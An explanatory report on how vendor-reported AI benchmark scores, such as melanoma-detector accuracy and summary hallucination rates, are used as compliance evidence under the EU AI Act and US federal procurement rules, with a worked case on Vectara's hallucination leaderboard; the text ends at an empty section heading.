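# Vendor-reported AI benchmark scores as compliance evidence in regulation and procurement

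## How a test score becomes proof of compliance

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish test scores for them, and buyers and regulators use those scores to decide whether a system is good enough. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), people choosing an AI system typically combine the company's own assessments with those of outside organizations. Some scores also matter legally, because the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

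Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An early example, MNIST, asks for the digit shown in each of a set of small handwritten images. The score is the share of right answers, about 99.87% for current methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the format to DARPA, the US defense research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s to find out whether the projects it funded were making progress. Benchmarks began as a way to compare research methods. Using them as evidence that a product meets a requirement came later and is more demanding. A single run can yield thousands of individual results, but the vendor (the company that develops or sells the system) usually quotes one number, the headline metric, to represent the system's quality.

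### A detector with 99.8% accuracy

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) opens with an app that is claimed to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". In statistics, accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Melanoma is very rare in the general population, so a useless program that answered "no melanoma" to every picture could score almost as well. If 20 people in 10,000 had a melanoma, the program would be right about the other 9,980, or 99.8%, and would miss all 20 patients.

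Accuracy hides the failure because nearly everyone tested is healthy, and because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors. Sensitivity and specificity reveal it. Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom a detector flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. The program above has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

The vendor's original claim was narrower. Skin Analytics announced the product's European approval in *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, which gives an accuracy rate of 99.8% "in ruling out cancer", compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. The headline of the Associated Press' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) kept those words, but the opening of the academic paper on accuracy left them out. The announcement doesn't explain how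 the rate was calculated. It most naturally means that 99.8% of the patients whom the system clears have no cancer, so the system missed a cancer in two of every 1,000 patients it cleared.

How good a 99.8% score is depends on who the patients are. Only 6% of urgent UK referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer, according to *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, a notice from NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on treatments. A program that cleared all of those patients would be right 94% of the time, so 99.8% would be a real improvement. In the general population, where skin cancer is much rarer, a program that cleared everyone could score just as well. The 99.8% figure also doesn't show how many healthy patients the system sends to a specialist, because a system that cleared only the most obviously harmless moles could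 reach it too. That has to be measured separately, and NICE cites early evidence that the system could roughly halve urgent referrals to dermatologists.

### Scoring a summary

Summaries are harder to score than digits or moles because a document has many acceptable summaries, not one right answer that somebody can establish in advance. Grounded summarization means summarizing a supplied document without adding anything it does not support. Its usual headline metric is the hallucination rate, the share of outputs that a judge finds to contain unsupported or false content. Reading thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so testers often use a judge model, a classifier or language model that scores another model's outputs.

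Suppose a document reads, "The clinic opened in 2019 and sees 400 patients a month." The summary under test reads, "The clinic, which opened in 2019, sees 400 cancer patients a month." The judge model compares the two texts and returns a number. One widely used judge comes from Vectara, which sells software for building AI systems that work from a customer's documents. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes its scale as running from 0 for hallucination to 1 for factual consistency, with a recommended cut-off of 0.5. If the clinic summary scores 0.1, it counts as a hallucination because it added the word "cancer". If 20 out of 1,000 summaries score below the cut-off, the hallucination rate is 2%, and the vendor can advertise 98% consistency.

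The judge checks whether the source text supports the output, not whether the output is true. In an example from the documentation for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, the source text gives Berlin as the capital of France and the output gives Paris. The output counts as a hallucination even though it is true. By the same logic, a summary that faithfully repeats a false document passes. A model's low hallucination rate on summaries therefore does not measure how often it is wrong when a user asks it a question without attaching a document.

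### Who does the testing

Standards bodies classify tests by who carries them out. *Learn the Basics*, an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the first party as the supplier, the second party as the purchaser or user, and a third party as an independent entity with no interest in the transaction between them.

A vendor testing its own system has the logs, the training data and the engineers, but it also has a stake in the result. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this a tension between access and independence. They do not think excluding vendors is the answer, since for many systems nobody else has the data that a rigorous evaluation needs. Only the buyer can test the system on its own documents with its own staff, but it rarely sees how the vendor built the system.

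Outside testers often lack the access that vendors have. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that developers who grant deeper access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. An outside tester may not qualify as a third party, because the international technical vocabulary Electropedia defines *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) as requiring independence both from the supplier and from users' interests in the product.

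A public leaderboard, on which one company ranks other companies' models, is hard to place in this scheme. The vendors on it do not run the test or choose what appears, which is an advantage over a vendor's brochure. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* states that many organizations rely on the company's leaderboard to decide which models hallucinate least. But a leaderboard entry is not an audit of the product a buyer receives. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims. The leaderboard's operator scores a model's answers to one set of tasks and has no reason to examine the records of a firm that has built a hospital product on that model.

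A test result is only one part of proving compliance, whoever runs the test. The international standard reproduced in NIST's *Conformity Assessment* defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". NIST's primer, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), breaks it into steps. A test or inspection produces evidence, someone decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirements, and someone then issues an attestation, a formal statement that it does. When vendors sign that statement about their own products, it is called self-attestation.

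A score becomes proof at the decision step, where a test that is too narrow can be accepted. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord and not the heating element will not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord.

### From "it scored 98%" to "it is accurate enough for us"

A buyer who concludes from a vendor's 98% score that the product is good enough for the buyer's own work is making six inferences, usually without listing them. Different kinds of evidence test different inferences.

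| What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The vendor obtained the score honestly | Experiments on inflated scores; official investigations |
| The judge was right | Comparisons of judge models with human readers |
| The sample was large enough | The benchmark's size and the way its makers chose the items |
| The test measures the quality the buyer needs | Studies of validity; theory of how incentives distort measures; comparisons of benchmarks with legal requirements |
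| The tested version is the one on sale | Contracts, version records and audits |
| The conditions of use resemble the test | Studies of systems in real use |

Laws and contracts bear on all six, because they determine who, if anyone, has to check.

The first link can fail even without fraud. A model's training data may unintentionally contain the test items or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. The safeguard is a held-out test, whose items the vendor has not seen. Years of reuse can also make a benchmark less reliable, as researchers adapt their methods to it. To check for this, one team rebuilt ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, with new pictures gathered in the original way. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, but their ranking stayed the same. The team attributed the drop more to subtle differences in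 the pictures than to over-adaptation. Whatever the cause, a researcher asking which method is better can still use the ranking, but a claim that a model is "accurate enough" depends on the level of its score.

A judge model's sensitivity is the share of real errors it catches, and its specificity is the share of correct outputs it passes. A judge that passes every good summary but catches only half of the bad ones will report a hallucination rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%. Vectara's *HHEM v2* describes general-purpose language models as inaccurate judges "in many cases", but Vectara sells an alternative, so the claim needs outside confirmation.

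Sample size is the easiest link to check. If a system gets 98 of 100 items right, the 95% margin of error puts its true rate between about 93% and 99.4%. With 980 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 96.9% and 98.7%. Both ranges assume that the items are a random draw from the cases of interest, which is often untrue. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever items were easy to get. Adding more items chosen this way does not make the sample random.

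The fourth link is construct validity, or how well a test measures the quality that its makers or users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to check it, including whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the quality, and whether scores correlate with tests of similar qualities and only with those. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks do than like the other bias benchmarks do. A good BBQ score may therefore mostly reflect reasoning ability. Bean and colleagues also reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of these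 had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and nearly half came with no justification or evidence of validity.

Even a valid test tends to stop being a good measure once people are rewarded for improving the score. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. For example, a hallucination rate might track the quality of summaries well when researchers first publish it. Once sales depend on the rate, a vendor has reason to train its model to copy sentences straight from the source or to write very little. Either could lower the rate without any cheating, and without making the summaries more useful. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre counted misaligned incentives and gaming among nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking. The paper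 cautions against treating benchmark results alone as assurance of safety or capability.

The last two links concern what happens after the test. Vendors adjust the underlying model and the software around it, and users change their habits, so Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". A benchmark score has the same weakness. Conditions of use matter as much. California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stopped driving. Lin and colleagues point out that the companies chose different routes and testing strategies, so a lower disengagement rate did not show that a car was safer. NICE dealt with a similar gap in the evidence for the skin cancer system by recommending it for three years while more evidence is collected. A health professional must also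 review the cases of patients with black or brown skin, for whom the system's performance is less certain.

Even when each step from score to compliance has sound evidence, the steps together may not support the conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a benchmark study showing that a model answers legal questions well and a law firm's study showing that lawyers using an AI tool produce good memos. Both findings can be right, but the first may not support the second, because one concerns a bare model and the other a product with document search and human review. This difference is easy to miss when both are described as "legal tasks". Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as hallucination-free, citing how they had built them, but a later evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds concedes that the ordinary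 theory of test validity already asks for a complete argument from score to use. In practice, this is difficult with AI because different organizations produce the pieces of the argument and somebody else assembles them afterwards.

What counts as a good enough score depends on how the system will be used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital that might use a melanoma detector to replace dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, or only to supplement visits to a general practitioner. The detector would have to outperform the dermatologists to replace their check-ups, but a lower level of performance might be enough for the supplementary role. The hospital cannot determine the threshold from the vendor's score alone. It has to weigh the harm of a missed cancer against that of a needless referral among its own patients.

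## What laws, contracts and buyers accept as proof

The EU's AI Act does not set that threshold for the hospital. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's text, requires vendors to design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it contains no figure for any kind of system. High-risk systems are either for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, law enforcement and public services, or part of products, such as MRI scanners, that already need an outside assessment under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

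"Accuracy" has a broader meaning here than in statistics. The Commission's request for technical standards, cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, defines it as the system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". A vendor could therefore declare a hallucination rate for a summarizing tool, or sensitivity and specificity for a melanoma detector.

Article 15 also obliges the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate", but for now the vendor chooses the test. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone is developing such benchmarks.

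### One document for the buyer, another for the regulator

Vendors must declare their system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use that accompany it. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the declared level to be the one against which the vendor tested the system "and which can be expected". The vendor must also list any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The declared figure is therefore a forecast as well as a test result. If a vendor tested its summarizer on clean news articles and knows that it does worse on scanned letters, the instructions should disclose this. Vendors have to include figures for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

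The reasoning behind the figure belongs in a second document, the technical documentation. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. The vendor must identify the version of the system, describe the test data and procedures, and include the test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. It must give the expected accuracy overall and the accuracy for specific groups, and explain why its metrics suit the system. It must also describe how it will evaluate performance after the sale.

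This second document is meant for regulators and outside assessors, and the Act gives buyers no general right to see it. A hospital receives the number, but it sees the vendor's argument that this is the right number only if its contract requires disclosure. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of this year's amendments, companies with up to 749 employees can now use simplified documentation, subject to financial limits.

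### Most vendors assess themselves

The European Commission's 2024 text of *Article 43* requires vendors to follow a procedure called internal control for all Annex III uses except biometrics (e.g. face recognition). The procedure doesn't involve a notified body, which is an outside organization that an EU member state has designated to assess products. Under the steps reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. The vendor therefore produces the test result, decides whether it is good enough, and signs the declaration.

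Vendors of biometric systems may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a vendor that follows one meets the corresponding legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). Where no standard exists, a biometric vendor must use a notified body. Vendors of exam-grading software assess themselves whether or not a standard exists.

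Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body that is not satisfied with the vendor's tests can require more tests or run its own. The Commission can extend this procedure to the other Annex III uses, but must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

For self-assessed systems, the first outside check may come after the sale, from the national authorities that supervise the market. They can impose fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt such checks will be easy, because outsiders may have limited access and resources for working out why a vendor chose a metric.

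### Four choices behind one figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that an authority would have to examine if it did open the file on a melanoma detector. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a technical decision that also determines whose errors matter and how much.

The first choice is which metric to use. Plain accuracy weighs all errors equally, so a developer may prefer to penalize a missed melanoma more heavily than a needless referral, but somebody then has to decide how much more. A factor of 20 means that one missed cancer is as bad as 20 needless referrals. Some ethicists reject putting a patient's death and a clinic's efficiency on a common scale at all. Annex IV requires the vendor to justify its metrics, but neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe which metric to use for a given purpose or how to justify it.

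Next, a vendor with several metrics has to decide how to balance them. Many developers combine two metrics into an F-score. One is sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall. The other is precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real. Imagine two detectors tested on the same patients, 90 of whom have melanoma:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas caught | 45 | 81 |
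| Melanomas missed | 45 | 9 |
| False alarms | 5 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
| F1 (equal weight) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| F2 (favors sensitivity) | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The usual version, F1, is twice the product of precision and sensitivity, divided by their sum. It gives both detectors the same score, although A misses half of the cancers and B misses a tenth. The general formula has a parameter, β, that shifts the weight:

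F = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity ÷ (β² × precision + sensitivity)

Setting β to 2 puts B far ahead. The effect of β is not proportional, so even a developer who knows how much more weight sensitivity should get can't easily turn that into a value for β. Reporting the two metrics separately avoids the problem but requires a threshold for each. Annex IV requires separate figures for groups of people but doesn't explicitly require a vendor to break a combined metric into its parts.

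The third choice concerns the data. A test set of 1,000 pictures might include 40 of dark skin. If the detector gets half of those wrong and makes ten mistakes on the other 960, its overall accuracy is still 97%. Developers try to prevent such distortions with stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test sets. This is difficult with many characteristics. Two sexes, five skin types, four age bands and two diagnoses make 80 combinations, so 1,000 pictures would average about 12 in each. Developers often match each characteristic separately instead, which can hide poor results for a combination such as older women with dark skin. Several pictures may also come from the same patient. If some are in the training data and others in the test, the score may overstate how well the detector handles new patients, so Uberti-Bona Marin and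 colleagues suggest that splitting the data by patient could be better.

The vendor still has to set the threshold. A natural comparison is with a human doing the same job, but the vendor must decide whether that means an average dermatologist or the best one, and whether the detector has to meet the threshold for every group of patients. It must also decide how to treat statistical uncertainty. If the threshold is 95% and the detector gets 960 of 1,000 cases right, the 95% margin of error runs from about 94.6% to 97%. The detector passes if only its measured score has to meet the threshold, but fails if the whole range does. Annex IV requires the vendor to state the expected level of accuracy "in relation to its intended purpose" but does not mention margins of error.

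Honest vendors can make all four choices differently and get very different figures for the same detector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues don't think the law could have fixed these choices in advance, because the uses vary so much. They want vendors to document their reasoning and regulators to build the expertise to question it.

### The standard is late, and so is the deadline

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn "appropriate" into requirements that a vendor can apply. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, identifies the Act's breadth as the main obstacle, since the same articles apply to very different techniques and uses.

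The standard for accuracy, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. An early comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*). The German institute's catalogue (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*) gives the English draft the date January 2027. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, refers vendors to the same draft in its non-binding guide to accuracy.

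The European standards organizations have shortened the remaining steps. A draft that does well in the public enquiry, the main round of consultation, can skip the final formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version, so the first edition of the accuracy standard could come out with known objections unresolved. CEN-CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

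Even when finished, the standard probably won't set thresholds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgments and that scientists disagree about acceptable error rates. They expect the standard to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. They also expect little guidance on those value judgments from two technical reports being prepared on narrower tasks, computer vision and natural language.

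CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the standard for quality management, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A vendor can now earn a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not yet for how it measures accuracy.

The delays led the EU to postpone the duties. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), received final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and is in force. Its preamble cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The duties for Annex III uses, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027, now apply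 from 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the same two dates for the accuracy requirement.

Many systems will be exempt from the requirement for longer. Orrick notes that an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the new duties only if the vendor substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the vendor having to justify its accuracy under Article 15. Until the duties apply, an accuracy figure for such a tool is a commercial claim that can be challenged under ordinary contract and consumer law, but not under the AI Act's accuracy rule.

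### What US federal agencies must ask for

US federal agencies have rules on what to request when they buy a large language model (LLM). Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued them in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memorandum implements President Trump's executive order requiring the government's LLMs to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It covers LLMs that agencies procure, but not national security systems, and agencies don't have to apply it to models they obtain under free open-source licenses.

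In every solicitation for an LLM, agencies must request the acceptable use policy, a summary document (known as a model, system or data card), resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Vought describes the cards as often including benchmark scores, but agencies do not have to obtain a score, and the memorandum sets no minimum.

Agencies that want more assurance may request items from an optional list. These include the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, and the vendor's benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy on ambiguous compared with straightforward questions. The benchmark item doesn't mention methods, so an agency that copies the list word for word could receive a score with no account of how the vendor produced it. The list also includes tools for comparing the outputs of different models, which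 would let an agency do some testing of its own.

Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that force vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. An agency can still test a model without seeing its weights, for example by sending it 1,000 questions and scoring the answers. Having the weights would make it easier to establish that the model on sale is the one the vendor tested, and to keep a fixed copy for later comparison. Without them, the agency depends on version records and the vendor's word. Vought also recommends that agencies consider requiring vendors to update their disclosures when they add new AI features or components.

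Agencies often buy AI through resellers or as part of a larger software package. The information they can get then depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate. The reseller that signs the contract may be passing on a benchmark score that it did not produce and cannot check.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The EU's accuracy duties for Annex III uses are due to begin nine days earlier, on 2 December.

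### What changes if a score is false

Vought also tells agencies to identify the relevant disclosure requirements in the contract as "material to eligibility and payment". The stated purpose is to support ending the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, though the memorandum does not mention that law.

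Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment is liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a vendor can't protect itself by declining to check. A statement is material if it would naturally tend to influence the decision to pay. Private individuals, such as the vendor's own engineers, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

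Suppose a government contract requires a vendor to report its accuracy score and identifies that requirement as material. The vendor reports 98%, but its own logs show 91%. The clause is written evidence, from before the dispute, that the government cared about the score. Without it, the government would have to prove this some other way, and the vendor could argue that nobody at the agency had looked at the number.

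In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but does not automatically make it material. If the government knows that a vendor has violated a requirement and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency weakens its case if it files model cards without reading them and keeps paying after learning of errors in them.

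The clause also does not help against a score that is true but uninformative. If the model scored 98% on a test of easy questions and the vendor described the test honestly, the vendor has made no false statement.

### What buyers do with the numbers

The best figures on buyers come from hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. It found that 65% used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of deteriorating. Of the hospitals with models, 79% used ones from the company that supplied their electronic health records, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had done so for bias.

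Nearly four in ten hospitals with a predictive model did not report checking its accuracy locally. Some may have relied on the vendor's figures and others on published studies, but the percentages don't separate the two groups. Hospitals were more likely to report local evaluation if they developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system, which suggests that local evaluation depends heavily on money and expertise.

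These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how much local evaluation hospitals do. A responsible hospital is expected to say that it evaluates models locally, and the person filling in the form may not know what each department did. A "yes" could mean a careful study of thousands of patients or a brief check in a spreadsheet. The percentages also don't show whether an evaluation ever led a hospital to reject a model. Most of these models predict risks from patient records, so the results may not apply to tools that write summaries.

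Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Interviewees across academia, product development and policy treated scores as a signal that one model was better than another. The academics generally found public benchmarks adequate for tracking research progress. Those working on products and policy often found benchmarks, including ones their own organizations had built for specific tasks, inadequate for substantial decisions. They complained that the benchmarks had poorly defined goals and did not resemble real use.

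The interviews by Hardy and colleagues offer some reassurance that professionals don't simply believe the headline metric. But the researchers chose people with direct experience of benchmarks, who probably know more about the weaknesses of benchmarks than an ordinary purchasing officer. Nineteen interviews are also too few to show how common a view is.

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed fewer than 20 employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional procurement process. The purchasing officer may therefore never see the product, and rules tied to a formal solicitation, such as the federal ones, do not apply to these acquisitions.

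### The case for relying on the vendor

A buyer may have good reason to accept a vendor's score. A proper local test needs a sample of the buyer's own documents or patients, experts to establish the right answers, and staff who can interpret the results. If 500 small clinics each tested the same product, they would repeat much of the same work, and most would have samples too small to reveal anything but severe failures. The vendor can run one large test and share the results with all of them.

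Vendors also have legitimate reasons to keep model weights and test items secret. If a company gave them to every prospective customer, competitors would soon have them too, and test items are not much use once they circulate widely. If agencies demanded the weights, the best vendors might stop bidding.

A declared figure deserves trust mainly because the vendor can be punished for lying. A signed test report identifies someone to hold responsible, and false statements can lead to contract termination, damages or fines. Under the AI Act, giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A vendor risks much less by printing an unexplained percentage in a brochure, so buyers have good reason to get the figure into the contract.

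Liability deters vendors only if somebody might find out, and the clinics that most need to rely on the vendor are the least able to catch an error. It also works better against invented scores than against badly chosen tests. The AI Act goes further than the US rules on badly chosen tests, because a vendor must declare the accuracy that "can be expected" and disclose known circumstances that would lower it. A vendor that knew its 98% accuracy would fall on scanned hospital letters, and did not disclose this, would be in breach even if the 98% were real. No authority can enforce that duty before December 2027.

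## A worked case: hallucination rates on document summaries

A vendor can find a hallucination rate for its summarizing tool without running a test. Vectara has ranked language models by hallucination rate since 2023 and had covered more than 130 by 2025, so there is a fair chance the list includes the model behind the tool. Vectara has also published enough about its method for an outsider to trace how it gets from the source documents to the final percentage.

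### How the leaderboard produces a percentage

Vectara launched the current version in late 2025. It sends each of about 7,700 articles to the model under test with the same prompt, which asks for a concise, factual summary and adds, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary can be at most 20% of the article's length. If an article is unreadable or has too little content, the model is supposed to reply with a set sentence saying it can't summarize it.

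Vectara's judge model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores each summary against its article and flags any that score below 0.5. The leaderboard doesn't weight hallucinations by severity, so a flagged summary with a wrong middle initial adds as much to the rate as one with an invented drug dose.

The verdict can also change with the version of the judge. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, which announces an update, gives the example of a summary about the film *Boyhood* that names a director and writers the source text doesn't mention. The first version of HHEM gave the summary 0.98, close to a perfect score, and the updated version gave it 0.26.

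The hallucination rate is the number of summaries the judge flags divided by the number of articles the model summarized. Refusals are excluded from both numbers. Suppose a model refuses the 100 hardest of 1,000 articles and the judge flags 27 of its 900 summaries, for a rate of 3%. If the model had also summarized the hard articles and the judge had flagged 20 of those summaries, the rate would have been 4.7%. Vectara therefore publishes an "answer rate" beside the hallucination rate, and it limited its launch chart of the top 25 models to those that answered at least 95% of the time.

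The older test handled refusals differently. According to Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard* project page as it stood on 12 August 2025, the company compared models only on the 831 of 1,000 documents that every model had summarized, so all models were scored on the same texts. In the current version, each model's rate covers whichever articles that model answered.

Because the leaderboard counts summaries and not individual claims, longer summaries have more chances to fail. If every sentence had a 1% chance of containing something unsupported, 3.9% of four-sentence summaries and 7.7% of eight-sentence summaries would fail. On the August 2025 list, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 65 words per summary and had a hallucination rate of 0.7%, while an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 averaged 139 words and had a rate of 7.7%. Length is only part of the explanation, since Google's much older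 Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words and had a rate of 18.3%.

The judge also ignores what a summary leaves out. If a hospital letter mentions a penicillin allergy and the summary omits it, the summary can get a perfect score. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) concede in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying the article. The 20% limit prevents a model from copying the whole article, but not from copying a few sentences.

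### What Vectara says the rate is for, and what it sells

On the August 2025 page, Vectara calls the rate "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". It also calls the leaderboard a good indicator of accuracy in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Vectara argues that nobody outside the labs knows exactly what each model was trained on, so there is no general way to check an answer to an arbitrary question. When a model summarizes a supplied document, the judge can check the summary against that document.

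In a guide on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Vectara describes the leaderboard more narrowly, as a way to assess how often models hallucinate in document summaries. The method supports only this narrower description.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to HHEM, a "hallucination corrector", and a RAG platform that attaches an HHEM score to every answer. It ends its post announcing the new leaderboard by recommending these products to readers who need to reduce hallucinations. Vectara also ranked its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, fifth on the August 2025 list, with a hallucination rate of 0.9% as scored by its own judge.

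None of this shows that the rates are wrong. Vectara has released an open version of the judge that anyone can run, and its researchers co-wrote the two papers that contain some of the most unfavorable evidence about HHEM. But Vectara sells the judge, uses it to run a leaderboard and enters its own model, so buyers should want someone else to check the results.

### Harder documents, higher rates

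The old test used short texts. Tamber and colleagues report that the articles, from sources such as BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the *Daily Mail*, had a median length of about 217 words. A quarter had 42 words or fewer. Vectara had also posted the dataset publicly, so vendors could have trained on it, deliberately or not.

By August 2025, the best models were nearly indistinguishable on this test. Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B had the lowest hallucination rate, 0.6%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%. On 1,000 documents, that is a difference of one summary. Vectara cited this clustering as a reason for replacing the dataset.

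The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) long, which is more than 20,000 English words. They cover law, medicine, finance, education, technology and other fields. Vectara has not made them public. It classes 3,792 of them as low complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a news article about panic attacks, and its high-complexity example comes from a technical manual on how a chip starts up.

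The new rates are much higher for most of the well-known models:

| Model | Old test, August 2025 | New test, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 1.4% at high reasoning effort, 4.9% at minimal | above 10% |
| xAI Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, then its successor 4.5 | 4.5% | above 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its successor 3 Pro | 2.6% | 13.6% |

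When the new test launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate. On the old test it had been slightly behind gpt-oss-120b. Unlike on the rebuilt ImageNet test, the models' order changed along with their scores, so a buyer who used the old list only to choose between two models could have picked the wrong one for longer documents.

Vectara attributes the higher rates to the longer and harder articles. Its breakdown supports this, since rates were consistently higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. But the company also changed the prompt, and apparently the judge. The August 2025 page lists HHEM-2.1 as the judge, while Vectara's comparison of commercial and open judges lists HHEM-2.3 as the version behind the leaderboard. A judge that catches more errors raises every model's rate even if the models have not changed. To separate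 these effects, someone would have to score the old summaries with the new judge.

An overall rate also depends on the mix of documents. Suppose a model hallucinates on 2% of the low-complexity articles and 8% of the high-complexity ones. Vectara's nearly even split would give it an overall rate of about 5%. An engineering firm that summarizes only technical manuals should expect a rate closer to 8%.

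### How well the judges agree with people

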